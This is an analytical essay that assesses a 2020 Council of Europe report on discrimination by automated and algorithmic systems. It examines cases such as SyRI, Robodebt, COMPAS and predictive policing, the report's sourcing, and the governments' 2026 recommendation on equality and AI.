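In 2007 the data protection authority criticised Waterproof because officials were matching water data without a suspicion of fraud or a worked-out risk analysis. But in 2010 the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, disagreed. As the Tweede Kamer notes, it held that water companies could lawfully pass on the addresses of benefit recipients with very high or very low consumption.

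Lacroix wrote that the targeting of poor neighbourhoods "could amount to discrimination", which was a fair way to put it. The state admitted that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The Hague District Court said that this alone was not necessarily unlawful. But because SyRI combined so much data with risk profiles, it might make connections based on bias, for example against people with a low income or a migration background. Since the model was secret, the court could not tell whether the safeguards removed this risk. It found that the state had failed to rule out discrimination, but did not find that anyone had suffered it.

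Stronger evidence appeared four years later, when the Tweede Kamer found that municipalities chose neighbourhoods for these projects without comparing them statistically with others, sometimes because they had found fraud there before. Suppose 2% of claimants commit fraud in each of two districts, and inspectors check 1,000 claimants in one and 100 in the other. They would find about 20 cases in the first and two in the second, so the first would look ten times worse when the city chose its next target.

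The inquiry also found that, during the black box project, officials tested whether being a first-, second- or third-generation migrant predicted welfare fraud. It called this a prohibited distinction. The resulting profiles had no statistical value and, as far as the inquiry knew, nobody used them. The attempt still shows that the court's concern about migration background was realistic.

### Robodebt

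Australia's Robodebt scheme probably did more harm than any other system in the memorandum. From 2016 the government automatically compared welfare recipients' earnings in tax office records with the earnings they had reported to the benefits agency. The tax office had yearly totals, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight.

For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year, and the software spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. It therefore wrongly assigns A$500 of income to every benefit fortnight, or A$6,500 in all. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the claimant appears to owe A$3,250.

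The claimant then had to prove the software wrong through an online form. Lacroix reported that some people never received the notice because it went to an old address, and that others had no access to the website. He also mentioned reports of suicides.

His description of the mechanism is accurate, but he left out what had happened in court. In November 2019, a week before van Veen testified, the government conceded in Australia's Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was not valid. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million, more than the "almost 600 million" that Lacroix said it had tried to claim. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from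 an earlier settlement.

None of this involved machine learning. The central mistake was to divide annual income by 26 and treat the average as what a person earned each fortnight. That average is correct for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the false debts fell on people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work. To show indirect discrimination, one would also need evidence that a protected group, such as women or disabled people, does more of that kind of work, and Lacroix gave no such figures.

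### Benefits, jobseekers and school grades

Universal Credit combines six British benefits into one. Software calculates each month's payment using information from employers, the tax authority and other departments. Lacroix wrote that the authorities admit to errors in roughly 2% of transactions each month. On three million payments, that would be 60,000 errors. The 2% figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed among claimants. If they were random, about one in five people who claimed for a whole year would get at least one wrong payment. If they affected the same people month after month, for instance because their employers reported wages late, fewer claimants would be affected, but each would suffer much more.

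He added that many people had lost benefits because they could not manage the online forms. This complaint concerns inequality more directly than the error rate does, since elderly and disabled people are probably over-represented among those who lost benefits this way. But he gave no numbers, and his only footnote for the passage cites a *Guardian* opinion column.

Swedish authorities dropped an automated system for jobseekers' activity reports in 2018, after 10 to 15% of its decisions were found to be wrong. Lacroix did not say who found the errors or in which direction they went. Some may have harmed people by wrongly stopping their benefits, while others may have cost the state money by wrongly sparing people a penalty. The error rate alone therefore does not show how many people the system harmed or who they were.

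Poland's system, introduced in 2014, sorted the unemployed into three categories using registration data and a computer-based interview. Lacroix wrote that the Supreme Court had "quashed" it, but the ruling came from the Constitutional Tribunal, a separate court, in June 2018. The judges objected that the government had set out the profiling rules in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. They did not find that the profiling treated any group worse.

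Lacroix said only that a similar system had been introduced in Austria in 2018, which was a missed opportunity. Austria's employment service used records of earlier jobseekers to estimate people's chances of finding work, and planned to use the estimates to decide what help to offer. Its developers published the formula in 2018. Being a woman or having a disability lowered a person's score, which the service said only reflected conditions in the labour market. PACE's original motion had warned about this mechanism, in which a system learns from past inequality and passes it on. SyRI, Robodebt and Universal Credit all worked by fixed rules, so they provide no evidence of this mechanism.

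The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a month before Lacroix's report came out. An administrative court lifted the ban that December, and in December 2023 Austria's highest administrative court set that decision aside.

In the summer of 2020 the pandemic prevented British pupils from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places in most of the UK. Teachers proposed grades, and England's exams regulator adjusted them with a formula that relied heavily on each school's earlier results. The formula lowered 39.1% of the grades in England, according to the *Guardian* headline in Lacroix's footnote. Some of these reductions were probably justified, because some teachers had probably been generous. But a brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record was likely to be marked down because of earlier pupils' results, which supports Lacroix's remark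 that the adjustment particularly affected disadvantaged areas. The government dropped the formula after four days and restored the teachers' grades.

### From error to discrimination

A system that is wrong about 10% of people in every group is bad but does not treat one group worse than another, whereas a system that is wrong about 1% of people, all of them migrants, does. To show that errors are discriminatory, you therefore have to know who suffers them or who can get them corrected. Lacroix did not have this information for Universal Credit or Sweden, but in paragraph 33 he gave three reasons for thinking that the burden is unequal.

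Lacroix writes that parliaments hardly discuss these systems, and that authorities refuse requests for information or do not understand their own software, so the unequal impact on poor people "often goes unnoticed". SyRI strongly supports the claim that these systems get little scrutiny. But secrecy can only explain why people might miss unequal treatment, and is not evidence that the treatment was unequal. Checking that requires disclosure. In the list of SyRI's indicators, a welfare recipient could get 50 points for never having asked for relief from local taxes, and the ministry asked in its own note whether such a person did not know about the relief or did not need it. Another indicator gave up to 100 points for spending five years on welfare without claiming certain extra assistance, though the ministry recognised that such a person might be living in severe poverty. Rules like these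 can put claimants under suspicion for not knowing their rights.

Lacroix also argued that people trust machines too much, and that when a system makes errors on a large scale, those least able to challenge it suffer most. This is his best argument because it works even when the errors are spread evenly. Suppose software makes 50 mistakes among 1,000 long-settled residents and 50 among 1,000 recent migrants. If 40 residents but only 10 migrants get their decisions corrected, 10 residents and 40 migrants are left with a wrong decision. There were obstacles to correcting errors in Robodebt, where some people never saw the notice they had to answer. Lacroix named the poor, the elderly, migrants and disabled people as at risk, but he had no data on how often each group got decisions overturned.

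His remaining reason was that governments deliberately aim these technologies at poor and marginalised people. Even a fraud detector that makes no errors treats people unequally if the state uses it on only some of those who might be cheating. Philip Alston, the UN rapporteur whom van Veen advised, wrote to the Dutch court that SyRI was "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door" in an area, while better-off areas escaped such scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) quotes his letter.

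Even if a government has to look for welfare fraud among people on welfare, this does not explain why it should check a claimant in a poor district more closely than one in the same circumstances elsewhere, or why it should pursue benefit fraud harder than other kinds. The Tweede Kamer inquiry supports Lacroix on the second point. Its members wrote that they had seen no sign of a comparable approach, with comparable consequences, to any other form of fraud.

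## The causes the report identified and its human-rights argument

In chapters 4 to 7 of the memorandum, Lacroix attributed discrimination by automated systems to the data, the goals designers choose, the lack of diversity among designers, and secrecy. He relied mostly on popular books, newspaper articles and general reasoning for these claims, and cited few experiments or official findings. Some of his explanations hold up well against outside research, but his claim about the lack of diversity among designers does not.

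### Historical and missing data

Software that learns from records of past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did. Lacroix went further and wrote that data are "never unbiased". That may be true, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which datasets to reject.

His clearest example is facial recognition, which he said works less accurately on dark skin. He cited no measurements, although good ones existed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rates were 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

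Lacroix thought a wider range of training photographs might fix some of these problems. He also wrote that Google could fairly easily correct its photo app, which had labelled Black people as "gorillas". But *Wired* reported in January 2018 that Google had only stopped the app from using the word, which ended the insult but did not correct the recognition error behind it. Police who use facial recognition to identify a suspect cannot solve the problem by blocking a word, and Lacroix rightly said that they would need a much better remedy.

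Data can also be missing altogether. Researchers long left women out of medical trials, so doctors know less about how women respond to drugs, and Lacroix concluded that software trained on the results will have the same gap. The exclusion is well documented and his prediction is reasonable, but he named no medical system that had harmed women in this way.

### Proxies that hide people and proxies that find them

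Many countries do not collect ethnic data and use the birthplace of a person's parents or grandparents instead. In paragraph 46, Lacroix pointed out that this misses minorities whose families have lived in the country for generations.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority. Within the minority, 600 have parents born abroad and 400 come from long-settled families. The bank refuses 30% of those 400 and 10% of everyone else. An auditor who sorts applicants by their parents' birthplace will find refusal rates of 10% for those with foreign-born parents and 10.9% for the rest. The minority will seem to do slightly better than the majority, and the auditor will miss the discrimination against the long-settled families.

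The bank's software may still find the 400 people through their postcodes. A proxy can therefore cause discrimination even when it is too crude to reveal it. Lacroix raised the risk of discrimination by proxy in paragraph 68, and Facebook's "hijab fashion" category shows that it is real.

Lacroix called for bias testing but did not ask for the data it requires, which must show who belongs to which group. Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023), in *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, written for the Council of Europe, found that Europe's lack of equality data makes such testing hard. They added that lawyers disagree about whether EU data protection law allows the use of sensitive data for this purpose. They suggested entrusting the data to institutions such as equality bodies and labour inspectorates.

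### The wrong objective

A system can also discriminate because it does what its designers asked. Lacroix gave the example of recruitment software designed to reduce the number of interviews. If it does this by choosing people who fit the existing company culture, it will keep the makeup of the workforce the same. Cleaning the data would not help, because the problem comes from the goal the designers set.

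This cause is well supported. The Facebook advertising experiments showed how predicting clicks can skew an ad's audience, and Lacroix did not use even stronger evidence from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied American software that chose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as less in need. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

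### The policing loop

In paragraph 53, Lacroix described, without giving figures, a loop in which police look for crime mainly in poor neighbourhoods, record more crime there as a result, and feed those records into software that sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of crime, and it sends 60 of its 100 patrols to North and 40 to South. If each patrol records five crimes a year, the city will record 300 crimes in North and 200 in South. A program that assigns next year's patrols in proportion to these records will again send 60 to North and 40 to South, so the bias persists but does not grow.

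If the city moves ten more patrols each year to the district with the higher score, that district has 70 patrols and 350 recorded crimes in the second year, while South has 30 patrols and 150 recorded crimes. By the fifth year South has no patrols and no recorded crime. Lacroix described this version, in which policing of the targeted areas increases, but whether it increases depends on how the city uses the scores.

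Both versions assume that the police discover every crime themselves. That is roughly true of drug possession but not of burglary, which victims usually report. If residents of each district also report 250 crimes a year, the first year's totals are 550 and 450. Patrols allocated in proportion are then split 55/45, and the next year's totals are 525 and 475. The gap halves every year if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

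Research on policing software shows why the type of crime matters. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. The study was a simulation based on police records and did not measure how officers used the software. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that such a system can keep sending police to the same area regardless of the true crime rate. In their model, reports from residents weakened this feedback loop but did not remove it.

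The evidence from real patrols is less alarming. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers followed either the algorithm's predictions or those of human analysts. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. However, Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, and the trial could not show whether the analysts were biased too. The loop is a sound mechanism, but Lacroix overstated it when he wrote that it happens "automatically".

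### COMPAS

Lacroix discussed COMPAS, the American program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, in a single sentence of paragraph 47. He called it "infamous" and a "regrettable case in point" of efficiency taking priority over fairness. He gave no error rate and did not say whom it had harmed. He left the subject largely to another committee.

The reference is also doubtful. Footnote 36 cites pages 146–150 and 164–165 of Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and places them in the chapter "Civilian casualties". Footnote 34 places page 95 in the same chapter. If both were right, the chapter would take up at least 71 pages of a ten-chapter book with fewer than 300 pages. Footnote 41 cites the same pages as footnote 36 for the policing loop. Lacroix may have mixed up two editions or copied the wrong numbers, but readers cannot rely on the notes to find his evidence.

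Better evidence was available in *Machine Bias* (2016), in which Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica examined the risk scores that the COMPAS program gave defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

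Both sides had valid arguments. When recorded reoffending differs between two groups, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which matters more. Lacroix contrasts efficiency with fairness, which obscures this choice between kinds of fairness. The reoffending records may also be skewed, because they depend on arrests and therefore partly on where police patrol.

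### Who builds the systems

Lacroix's strongest causal claim is that the lack of diversity in technology companies "translates directly into discriminatory AI". He supported it with Safiya Umoja Noble's work on search engines, online forms that work only for people with simple life histories, and chatbots with subservient female characters. These are examples of poor or stereotyped design, but he did not show that a more diverse team would have designed them differently.

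Bartoletti and Xenidis called a similar claim "widely held" and gave an example from Google. Five men developed *Quick, Draw!*, a game that learned to recognise objects from people's drawings, and it failed to recognise high heels as shoes. But they also reported that the game's early users had drawn men's sneakers. Those drawings could explain the failure regardless of who developed the game.

Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested the claim more directly in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), which appeared a few months before Lacroix's report. About 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict people's mathematical ability, and the researchers randomly varied their training data, incentives and advice. Biased data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, but engineers from the same demographic group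 tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups improved the results.

Diversity may therefore help a team notice mistakes, but the word "directly" is not justified. In the resolution, Lacroix made the more defensible claim that a lack of diversity "heightens the risk" that developers will overlook discrimination. The case for opening these careers to women and minorities does not depend on either claim, because fair access to good jobs is worth having even if the software stays the same.

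### Secrecy

The last cause, secrecy, stops people from discovering and correcting unfair treatment, whereas the other causes produce it. In his appendix, Lacroix explained that a system can be called a "black box" either because its machine-learning model is too complicated for people to follow fully or because a company keeps its methods secret as intellectual property.

Secrecy and complexity require different legal remedies. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula. But an applicant would learn almost nothing from a published model with millions of numerical settings, so letting an outsider test the model with invented applicants is more useful.

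Lacroix gave the example of Parcoursup, the French website for university applications, where students could not get an explanation for their rejections, and cited a 2019 decision of the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body. The French state had published the code of the national system, but universities ranked applicants with their own formulas, and the law protected the confidentiality of their selection panels. Parliament had created this secrecy and could remove it. In April 2020, five months before Lacroix's report, France's Constitutional Council ruled that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round, along with the extent to which they had used algorithms.

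### Why Lacroix treated bias as a human-rights problem

Lacroix argued in paragraph 63 that algorithmic bias is "not a purely technical problem". Algorithmic systems affect who can work, rent a home or receive benefits. States have a duty to protect equal access to these things, so they cannot leave the problem to engineers or to companies' voluntary ethics charters. If discrimination by software should count as discrimination, this argument holds even without proof that AI discriminates more than people do.

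The European Convention on Human Rights supports Lacroix's human-rights argument less fully than he implied. As Bartoletti and Xenidis explain, Article 14 bans discrimination only in connection with another Convention right, such as private life. Protocol No. 12 bans discrimination more generally, but only 20 of the 46 member states had ratified it by 2023. Someone rejected by a private employer's software will usually have to rely on national or EU law, which is a good reason for Lacroix's focus on national legislation.

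He wanted that legislation to have an open list of protected grounds, so that courts could recognise grounds that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also wanted it to cover indirect discrimination and discrimination by association. The European Court of Human Rights already accepts that a neutral rule can be discriminatory. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the authorities had used psychological tests to place children in special schools. In the city of Ostrava, more than half the pupils in these schools were Roma, compared with about 2% in ordinary primary schools. The court treated statistics like these as enough to require the government to justify the practice, and it found discrimination. Applicants could challenge a software-run test in the same way.

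Lacroix recommended sharing the burden of proof, as the EU's equality directives do. If a woman shows that a company's software invited 30% of male applicants to interview but only 10% of equally qualified women, a court may presume discrimination, and the company must then prove that there was none. But she may have no way to obtain the figures she needs to establish that presumption.

Lacroix blurred the burden of proof in discrimination cases with a separate issue, the presumption of innocence. Under that presumption, a benefits agency that accuses a claimant of fraud should have to prove it, a burden Robodebt reversed. Lacroix also wanted employers to carry more of the burden when women accuse them of discrimination. That position is defensible too, but the presumption of innocence doesn't support it, because the employer is the accused.

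His other demands would make it easier to find discrimination without waiting for a victim to sue:

- Equality bodies should have the powers and money to support people bringing cases.
- Developers should test for bias before a system goes into use and regularly afterwards, especially if it continues to learn.
- Governments should notify parliament before they deploy such technology.
- Public authorities should record their use of it in a public register.

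The resolution put to the vote left out some of Lacroix's ideas. It does not explicitly call for an open list of grounds of discrimination, and it calls only for victims not to face a "disproportionate" burden of proof. It also omits his suggestions that public authorities build alternatives to commercial algorithms and that states consider new rights, such as a right to human autonomy.

### Innovation and human bias

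One objection is that testing, notices and registers cost money and could delay useful systems. Lacroix replied in paragraph 81 that he wanted to regulate innovation "in a manner that is proportionate to the issues at stake", without hindering it. His appendix suggests voluntary charters for the least sensitive uses and binding law for the most sensitive.

This is a sensible principle, but he did not apply it to all his demands. Lacroix wanted parliaments notified of any AI-based technology that public authorities use, and the technology entered in a register, however low the risk. Since his definition covered simple automated calculations, parliaments might receive so many notices that they overlooked the dangerous systems. He also did not estimate the costs.

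In its reply to the recommendation Lacroix drafted, the Committee of Ministers pointed out that AI can help to "detect and mitigate human bias". An audit study is easier to run on a program than on a human recruiter, who would remember the first of two matching applications. Software can also search thousands of past decisions for signs that officials treated one group worse. This doesn't refute Lacroix, but banning an imperfect system could leave people with a more biased human process that is harder to examine.

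### The governments' 2026 recommendation

The member states' governments returned to the subject on 4 March 2026, when the Committee of Ministers adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026). The recommendation has the governments' agreement, which the Assembly's resolution lacked, but it is not binding. It covers most of what Lacroix had asked for, often in weaker terms.

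| Subject | Lacroix's proposals, 2020 | Ministers' recommendation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected grounds | Open list, covering association and inference through proxies | Open list, naming discrimination by proxy |
| Burden of proof | Shared, on the EU model | Apply existing rules or consider new ones |
| Equality bodies | Full powers and resources | Resources, and possibly a right to test systems |
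| Testing | Required before and after deployment | Impact assessments, with continuous testing "strongly" encouraged |
| Parliament | Regular debates and advance notice | Oversight, with debates where appropriate |
| Public registers | Required for public authorities | Contribute to, maintain or "consider" creating them |

The ministers were clearer than Lacroix about proxies, since they named and defined discrimination by proxy. They asked for less than he did on registers, and only for systems with a significant impact on human rights. That threshold would at least avoid the many minor entries that Lacroix's version might produce.

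The section on the burden of proof is weaker, since a state can comply by applying its existing rules, but it is also more inventive. If a state considers new rules, the Council of Europe text suggests shifting the burden when someone alleges that a company took no steps to prevent bias, and apparently also when the company breaches a duty to disclose information. States should also make companies document the steps they take. A company without records could then struggle to defend itself, which would help complainants who cannot inspect the system.

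The ministers also addressed the gap in Lacroix's testing plan by encouraging states to review their laws on collecting equality data. They wanted equality bodies to be able to sue in their own name where national law allows. This power matters when victims do not know that an algorithm has treated them worse.

The ministers' recommendation and the Assembly's resolution both call for "adequate parliamentary oversight and public scrutiny" of public authorities' use of AI and mention regular parliamentary debates, so the drafters may have borrowed from the resolution. But this overlap does not prove that Lacroix influenced the ministers. The recommendation cites neither the resolution nor his report, and its documented origin is the 2023 study in which Bartoletti and Xenidis proposed a recommendation on this subject.

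Putting it into practice has only begun. The Council of Europe's anti-discrimination committee plans to compile promising national practices or tools by 2027, according to the organisation's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*. In *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026), the organisation also announced a tool for detecting algorithmic discrimination and finding redress.

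Lacroix also called for binding international standards. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, but the treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

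Even if the treaty were in force, it would leave governments some choice about how to deal with private companies, which are the subject of half of Lacroix's cases. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".
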